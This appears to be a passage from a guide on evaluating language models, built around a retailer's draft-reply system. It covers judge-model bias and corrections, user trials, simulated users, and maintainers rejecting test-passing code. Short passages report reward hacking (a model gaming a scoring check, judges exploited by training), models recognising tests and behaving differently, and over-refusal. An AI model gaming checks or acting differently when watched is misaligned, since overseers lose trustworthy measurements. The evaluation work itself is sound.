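A judge model may also favour its own answers, but a high mark doesn't prove bias, because the answer may be good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates bias from quality by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other judges give that answer. Written criteria do not remove the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it could significantly skew scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations marked against detailed criteria.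 The bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and weaker for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Judges from the Llama family showed no strong preference for their own answers.

*AI Evals* says it is "usually fine" to use the same model for the task and the judging. That seems reasonable for finding faults in a single system, but it is riskier for the retailer, whose large prompted model might be built on the same model as the judge while the small tuned one is not.

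Judges' verdicts also depend on how a request is worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges reworded versions of the same requests and compared how much their verdicts changed with how much they changed between identical runs. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the one that used an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to the levels of a scale but kept their descriptions, and the change affected every judge to some extent. Both results are reasons to prefer pass-or-fail questions.

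A more worrying experiment reversed the criterion, so a correct judge should have reversed its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that this happened for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. The retailer can easily repeat this test with a few criteria reversed by its own staff.

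Judges are also unreliable on questions they could not answer themselves, and supplying the right answer may not fully solve this. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often disregard a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The researchers created the conflicts by swapping in wrong references, so the result does not show how often this happens in practice. But a judge may also not expect the retailer's fourteen-day refund rule, so the labeled test drafts should include some that depend on such local rules.

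### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

Agreement between judge models and people varies greatly by task. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68.34% of chatbot comparisons, a task on which people often disagree with each other. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement with people on whether GPT-4o had answered legal questions correctly.

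| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 61.2/72.0, or 85%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 27.1/28.0, or 97%. (*AI Evals* counts a failure as the "positive" result, so its true positive rate is this section's specificity.) This judge was too strict, passing 62.1% of answers while people passed 72.0%. Overall agreement and kappa do not show the direction of the error.

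Let θ be the true pass rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge passes a share θ × Se of all drafts correctly and a share (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) by mistake. Its observed pass rate p is therefore

p = θSe + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + (1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. With a judge whose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95, a true pass rate of 82% appears as 74.7%, and one of 20% as 22%. This judge therefore makes good systems look worse and very poor ones look better. The formula's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes bad drafts as often as good ones, in which case no correction is possible.

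### What a judge adds to human labels

The retailer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled drafts, which makes the corrected score less certain. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where the judge scores n drafts and people label m₁ good and m₀ bad ones. Judging more drafts shrinks only the first term. A small J inflates the whole expression.

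Suppose supervisors mark 200 random drafts and rate 164 of them good, and the judge scores those and 5,000 more. With the accuracies above, the corrected pass rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The 200 human marks alone would give a standard error of 2.7 points, so the judge adds very little precision.

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same data. It starts with the human result and uses the judge to adjust it:

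estimate = H + λ(J_U − J_L).

H is the human pass rate on the labelled drafts, J_L is the judge's pass rate on those same drafts, and J_U is its pass rate on the unlabelled ones. If the labelled drafts happen to be unusually good, the judge will tend to pass more of them than of the unlabelled ones, and the adjustment lowers the estimate. The weight λ minimises the variance of the estimate and approaches zero when the judge is useless. In the retailer's example, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, which would take about 440 human marks to reach without the judge.

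A weak judge brings no such saving. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on votes from Arena, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless. The tuned adjustment narrowed them to 0.27 to 0.30. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges seem to have added no precision.

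Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges was accurate enough on Arena data for the corrected score to give a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to help, even at the most favourable pass rate of 50%.

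The older correction has the advantage of remaining valid when the share of bad drafts in the labelled set differs from the share in the traffic, as it will if the retailer has gone looking for failures. Basic prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs labels on a random sample of the drafts being scored. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

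### When the judge is less accurate on one version

Using the same judge for both candidates doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), which examines when offline scores can replace a live trial, shows that a small difference in the judge's accuracy between two versions can reverse a result. In its example, the true pass rate is 63% for the old version and 65% for the new one. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version's outputs. The table compares a judge that is equally accurate on the new version's outputs with one whose sensitivity on them is 0.87.

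| | Old version | New version, sensitivity 0.90 | New version, sensitivity 0.87 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True pass rate | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Good outputs the judge passes | 56.70% | 58.50% | 56.55% |
| Bad outputs the judge passes | 1.85% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Judge's pass rate | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Apparent change | | +1.70 points | −0.25 points |

With equal accuracy, the judge shrinks the two-point gain by a factor of 0.85, the value of J, and its direction is safe. With the lower sensitivity, the gain appears as a small loss. Writing 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, the general formula is

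apparent change = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)(θ₁ − θ₀) + (Se₁ − Se₀)θ₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀)(1 − θ₁).

Here the first term is +1.70 points, the second is −0.03 × 65, or −1.95 points, and the third is zero.

The formula does not include the number of test cases, so a larger test only narrows the interval around −0.25. With a million outputs from each version, the retailer would confidently reject the better model. If the retailer knew only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differed by at most three points between versions, the true change could be anything from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

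The retailer can solve this problem by having people label drafts from both versions, then correcting each pass rate with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that version. For the new version, (0.583 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.87 + 0.95 − 1) gives the true 65%. However, the retailer would need about 1,770 drafts labeled good from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in sensitivity.

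Estimating the gain directly requires less hand-marking. Supervisors mark both versions' drafts for a random set of messages, and the retailer applies prediction-powered inference to the differences between the versions. In the earlier paired comparison, detecting a four-point gain with hand-marking alone took about 875 messages. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would reduce the number marked by hand to about 490, if it also scored many thousands of other messages and its errors on the two drafts were independent.

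Fiedler found a much larger reversal in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of human labels widened this false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The judges were far less accurate on Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than on Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Prediction-powered estimates with labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

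Before trusting a corrected comparison, a team should therefore report J for each model and the difference in J between the models, with confidence intervals. The comparison can still be wrong when the interval for the difference includes zero. This happened on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal but shared labels produced a false lead for Qwen.

### Fine-tuned styles and training against the judge

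Fine-tuning often changes a model's style along with its accuracy, so a judge's error rates are likely to differ between the tuned model and the baseline. The retailer's tuned model has learned from staff replies, so its drafts may be shorter and plainer than the baseline's. A judge that associates length with completeness will fail more of the tuned model's good drafts than the baseline's, as in Schultzberg's example. Bias can also favor the tuned model. If its training examples came from the judge's own model, its drafts may resemble text that the judge tends to pass, even when they are wrong.

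Using a judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning is riskier still, because a bad draft that the judge passes earns as much reward as a good one. Training then makes both more common, and the judge's specificity on the new model's outputs can fall. T-Tech's model learned to exploit a scoring rule in the same way, satisfying an automatic check by printing only the initial letters. Suppose the true pass rate stays at 63% while specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The judge's pass rate rises from 58.55% to 62.25%, an apparent gain of 3.7 points. Repeatedly editing a prompt to raise a judge's score can have the same effect.

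Using a different judge for the final test helps only if it catches the errors that the training judge misses, and the retailer cannot know whether it does without human labels. Labels collected before training don't help either, because they measure the judge's accuracy on the kind of drafts the model wrote before training. Supervisors should grade a random sample of the drafts that the judge passed from each version, without knowing which version wrote each draft. In this example, about 3% of the old version's passed drafts would be bad, compared with 9% of the new version's, and grading 300 from each would usually reveal the difference.

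## Testing the whole system with its users

Suppose the retailer has trained a new version, and supervisors and a well-checked judge model have both marked its drafts as good enough to release. Those marks apply to drafts written in a test, but in use the production software builds each request, customers write in their own way, and busy staff decide what to send. Even if the marks are accurate, the release can still go badly because the deployed system differs from the tested one or because people do something unexpected with the drafts.

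### The same model in different surroundings

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write a system's behaviour in use as

B = f(M, S, C).

M is the model's weights, S is the interface and the rest of the configuration, and C is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision.

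The researchers varied S by giving three models four different system prompts and asking 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each. One prompt told the model to help users check its answer, for example by stating its assumptions. Two raters scored this help from 0 to 2 in each of the 180 transcripts, without knowing which prompt had been used. The table shows average scores for the 12 questions that left out important details.

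| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for help with checking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Claude's gain is far too large to be chance, but Llama's drop could be. GPT-4o's result is puzzling because it fully followed the checking prompt in an illustration in the same paper, made outside the blinded test. With 12 transcripts per average, the test shows that a prompt can help one model much more than another, but it doesn't show which models will respond in general. Even if the retailer's large model cites the relevant policy passage when prompted to, the retailer still has to test whether the tuned model does too.

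The users' language can matter as much as the prompt. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 12 medical questions in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Five were small models that run on ordinary computers with weights stored at reduced precision, and the sixth was a leading commercial model. Two Hausa speakers scored all 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one and −1 for a harmful one.

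The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the commercial model averaged 2.00 and 1.75. Two of the small models were fine-tuned for medicine, but they did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size. One of the medical models timed out on most of the Hausa questions, and a general model answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili.

The study is small, and its comparison with the commercial model rests on fewer answers than it appears to. Service errors removed some of that model's answers, and the published averages are possible only if it answered just the four tuberculosis questions in each language. On those questions, the small models averaged about 1.6 in English and 0.05 in Hausa, so the gap remains. But eight answers cannot show that the commercial model is safe in Hausa. The raters also agreed poorly on which answers were harmful (a kappa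 of 0.22). An estimated 25% or 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, depending on how the researchers treated the disputed cases. The evidence for the drop in correctness is much stronger, because the second rater independently gave the small models' Hausa answers an average of 0.18. A clinic that uses one of these models to serve Hausa speakers cannot rely on the model's English score.

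Memory makes the configuration differ from one user to the next. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and compared the answers with those the same models gave without any history. Asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. Some of this difference may come from the chat products' built-in instructions, which also differed between the two conditions.

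Only four of the 13 prompts were benchmark questions, and the researchers had picked ones whose answers already varied. For a larger test, they simulated ten users by adding old conversations or a personal profile to 514 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. One model's score varied between simulated users by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. If the retailer's system will remember earlier conversations, its test messages should include realistic histories, some of them from customers who have complained before.

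Models can also sometimes recognise a test, perhaps from a placeholder name or an order number that matches no order, and behave differently. A good score is then weaker evidence about behaviour with real customers, especially if the test was designed to detect misconduct. The retailer can make its test cases look more like real traffic and check whether the model behaves the same way on logged messages.

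### Medical advice from a chatbot

Even if the configuration matches exactly, a test of the model leaves out what people tell it and what they do with its answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to act out. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Doctors had agreed in advance on the right action for each of the ten scenarios and listed the relevant conditions.

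When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to less than half the time.

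Part of the problem was that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, so users often saw a correct suggestion and did not use it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of which were correct, and users were not very good at picking the correct ones. In one case, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

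The researchers also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how well people do with a chatbot now. The design is still worth copying because it measured the model alone, people with the model, and people without it.

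### Programmers with coding assistants

People's own impressions cannot replace that comparison. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts.

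That slowdown may be out of date. METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains are probably larger because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some programmers would not join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record the time spent on each task.

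The retailer would have the same problem if it let staff choose which messages to include in a trial. It should assign the messages itself and count every one, including any that staff leave unfinished.

A survey avoids the recruitment problem but again relies on respondents' impressions. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between believed and measured effects.

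### Clinicians with an automatic check

Clinicians in Kenya who had an AI tool did better on some measures than those without it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool, AI Consult, from GPT-4o and a long prompt. It reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice or red for an alert the clinician must open.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 patient visits and compared clinicians who had access to the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the notes, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so a team relying on its ratings would have reported a larger benefit. Staff of Penda and OpenAI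 wrote the study.

Much of Penda's work went into the software around the model. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. While developing the automatic version, Penda tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. In another early design, closing one red alert could trigger the next. Grading the model's advice on stored notes would not have revealed either problem.

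*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool with 103 Penda clinicians and 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, affected 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the control group. For secondary outcomes, experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

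The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show that patients fared better, though a modest benefit remains possible. The tool comments on what clinicians write, so it may have improved the records more than the care. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed 19.5% of them and did not follow 23.2% at all.

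### Designing a study for the retailer

The retailer should recruit the staff who will use the drafts, both new and experienced. Alibaba's trial included only agents with less than a year in the job, who may have had more to gain from suggestions. If the retailer later wants the model to answer customers directly, it will need to recruit customers too.

The study can use old messages as tasks, sampled by type of request and with personal details removed. Some should come with a wrong draft, to measure how often staff catch mistakes. Participants should know that drafts can be wrong but not which ones are.

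One group answers without drafts, and each of the others receives drafts from one of the two models. The retailer should also grade the drafts before staff edit them. If 85% of the drafts are correct but only 80% of the edited replies are, staff are making the drafts worse, and a better model might not help much.

The main outcome should be whether the final reply is correct and complete, as judged by supervisors who do not know which group wrote it. The retailer can also record the total time per reply, including time spent checking the draft. Before the study starts, it should settle on these measures and try the whole procedure on a few people. Bean and colleagues ran three small pilots and rewrote their instructions as a result.

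The retailer also has to decide whether to randomise tasks or people. METR randomised tasks so that it could compare each programmer's work with and without AI. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, because someone who had seen the tool's advice would probably remember it when treating the next patient. The retailer's staff may likewise pick up phrases and rules from the drafts, which is a reason to keep each person in one group throughout.

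That choice requires a larger study. Suppose 40 people write 25 replies each, and the correlation between one person's replies is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. The study also cannot measure repeat contacts, because it uses stored messages.

### Simulated users

Repeating such a study after every prompt change would be expensive, so many teams have a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well this works on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. They had 451 people play the customer, then replaced them with 31 simulators while keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest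 simulators.

Simulated customers were generally easier to serve than people. They tended to supply all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. However, the agent succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex role-play instructions. They also prompted one simulator to behave more like the people in the study. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

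In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Switching simulators changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a team relying on them could overlook problems that particularly affect these customers. In the medical study, too, simulated patients differed from real participants, naming a relevant condition far more often (60.7% of the time) and struggling with different scenarios.

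The inflation may also be larger for one candidate than for the other. If the retailer's tuned model handles vague messages badly, a simulated customer who volunteers the order number, the date and the reason for writing would hide that weakness, and the tuned model could win a comparison it would lose with real customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For the retailer, that would mean simulating customers after each prompt change and testing with people before a release.

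### Three levels of testing at NIST

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme combines model testing to confirm the capabilities a developer claims, red teaming to provoke failures, and field testing to find good and bad effects in ordinary use. For a meal planner, model testers sent a fixed list of requests, such as hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get recipes with forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal around their own diet and stopped when they felt they had what they needed.

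Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot that Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that avoids spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

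The scores are comparable across a row but not down a column, because each application had a different task. The TV guide scored best in model testing and worst with ordinary users, while the meal planner did the reverse. Model testing used only three to eight requests per task, and one of the meal planner's requests was for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few field testers are likely to have wanted. The pilot therefore shows that results can differ between levels, but gives little idea of how much they usually differ. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels, so a good result at one level does not offset a bad one at another.

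The retailer can divide its own testing the same way. Its offline test set already covers model testing, and the user study would serve as a field test. For red teaming, colleagues could pose as customers and try to get someone else's address or a refund they are not owed. ARIA also counts over-refusal as a failure, so the retailer should include some legitimate requests, such as a customer asking to change the delivery address on their own order.

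## Work that passes the tests and is still rejected

The retailer may find in its user study that staff throw away drafts that meet every written requirement. The best evidence on how often this happens, and why, comes from programming. Many software projects let outsiders propose changes to the code, and the people responsible for the project, called maintainers, decide whether to merge each change into the software. Researchers can therefore compare automatic test results with a maintainer's decision on the same change.

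### Maintainers and code that passed

In March 2026, METR published such a comparison, based on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, but nobody told them where each fix came from. They either accepted each fix or requested changes and gave a reason.

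The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even on the adjusted figures, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

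Dividing by 68% is the same as applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. This assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good fixes but never accept bad ones. If they accepted one bad fix in ten, the 34% would become 41% instead of 50%, so the true gap may be larger. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%, and the standard error of 2.7 does not include that uncertainty.

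The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest may have stricter standards or just a stricter reviewer.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting fixes that had passed the tests. Some fixes had a core failure, meaning they did not solve the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others damaged code elsewhere in the project. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing fixes. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the additional passing fixes for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's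 models.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. It checked failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The true share of such problems may be higher, because OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests are too strict.

The review was harsher than usual in that the models could not revise their work after reading a maintainer's comments. It was more lenient in that maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. Maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that projects usually run on each change, and they may have recognised some of the old human fixes. The finding on trends is weak. Acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the researchers counted only models that were the best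 of their time.

Better prompting could probably fix many of the faults, so METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. It also does not claim to compare AI with people on equal terms, because programmers usually get feedback and try again. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but warns against taking a 60% score to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real problems.

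The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the evidence on later ones is mostly anecdotal. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that despite impressive benchmark results, early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing answers and tasks that the model ended too soon. OpenAI believes some of them tested a version without its last-minute improvements. If so, they reviewed a different configuration from the one customers received.

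### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a client's standard to many other kinds of work. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly collected from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and audio production. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the original brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if at least two of them decide that its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it.

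The researchers first tried scoring each project against detailed written criteria. These were often not enough, particularly for design, because work could meet them and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators therefore judge each project as a whole and explain their decision in writing.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupted files. Some had several of these faults. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that the model scored 41.3% on the index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The 2025 list of faults is therefore probably out of date, although the best of these models still fails on more than half of the projects.

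Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on which projects to accept. This weakness matters more now that agents succeed on around 40% of projects, and the researchers expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

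OpenAI's GDPval instead compares an AI's work with a human expert's. Professionals write tasks based on their own work, and experts from the same occupation compare the two results without knowing which is which, according to *GDPval Benchmark Design*. The published score is the percentage of tasks on which the AI's work wins or ties. At the launch in September 2025, the best model scored 47% on 220 tasks, CoinGeek reported. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There are newer models, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

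A GDPval grader decides which of two pieces of work is better, while a Remote Labor Index evaluator decides whether a client would accept one of them. An AI-written report can therefore beat an expert's report and still fail by the Remote Labor Index's standard, because a client would send both back. It can also lose to an excellent report and still pass, because a client would have paid for it anyway.

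The gap between 84.9% and 41.3% is partly due to differences in the tasks and models, not just the difference in standards. GDPval consists of separate tasks, whereas the index uses whole projects, many of them involving video, sound or 3D design. The index's standard is more useful for the retailer, whose staff have to decide whether to send a draft, not whether it is better than a colleague's.

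### Companies that merge more AI-written code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of trouble at a software company that relies heavily on AI, though some might be expected if maintainers would reject half of the AI-written code that passes its tests. The study followed 802 developers at the company, whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output meant merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted.

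By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. After adjusting for author, month and size, the researchers found that the company merged AI-labelled pull requests as often as others. They attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers cannot tell from the data how much of it came from AI.

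Unlike the models in METR's study, these developers could correct the AI's work before submitting it and revise it after review. The result therefore fits METR's view that many of the faults are fixable.

But the company's standard for accepting code also changed. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the number of pull requests had roughly tripled, the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. He et al. warn that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become lenient or automated. Counting changes that were later undone also misses bugs that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but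 it cannot show that the company's reviewers would have accepted the same code before the standard changed.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the effect of AI tools past the merging of code to the release of software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. AI raised the number of commits (recorded sets of code changes) by as much as 180%. Pull requests rose by about 150%, the number of projects per developer by 50%, and releases, the versions published for users, by only 30%.

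The two studies are compatible. Both found that pull requests at least doubled, and He and colleagues did not measure releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the smaller effect on releases by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which means that neither can easily replace the other. To see what this implies, suppose that code C and human effort H have equal weight in a single stage. Its output is then

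Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If C and H both start at 1 and C doubles, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because the same people still have to handle the code.

Code waiting for a reviewer has not been rejected, so the drop from 180% to 30% does not measure how much AI-written code was unacceptable. The study's data on app marketplaces come closer to measuring acceptance. The number of new apps has grown moderately, but their total use in the first three months after launch has not, and a larger share of them attract almost no users. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people take time to find them.

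### Missing requirements, taste and distrust

When staff reject a draft that meets the specification, the specification may have omitted something, or the staff may have different tastes or not trust the model. The retailer needs to know the reason, because writing a new requirement can fix an omission but not distrust.

There is good evidence that missing requirements explain some rejections. Many projects have conventions that their maintainers know well but that don't appear in a bug report. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote down what makes a change fit to merge in their own projects. Their criteria cover test quality, scope and style as well as correctness. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a model's score depends on both hidden tests and these written criteria. Many reasons for rejection can therefore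 be turned into requirements, but the work takes more than 40 hours per task.

In a core failure, by contrast, the fix does not solve the reported problem. The specification already required it to, so only the test needs repair.

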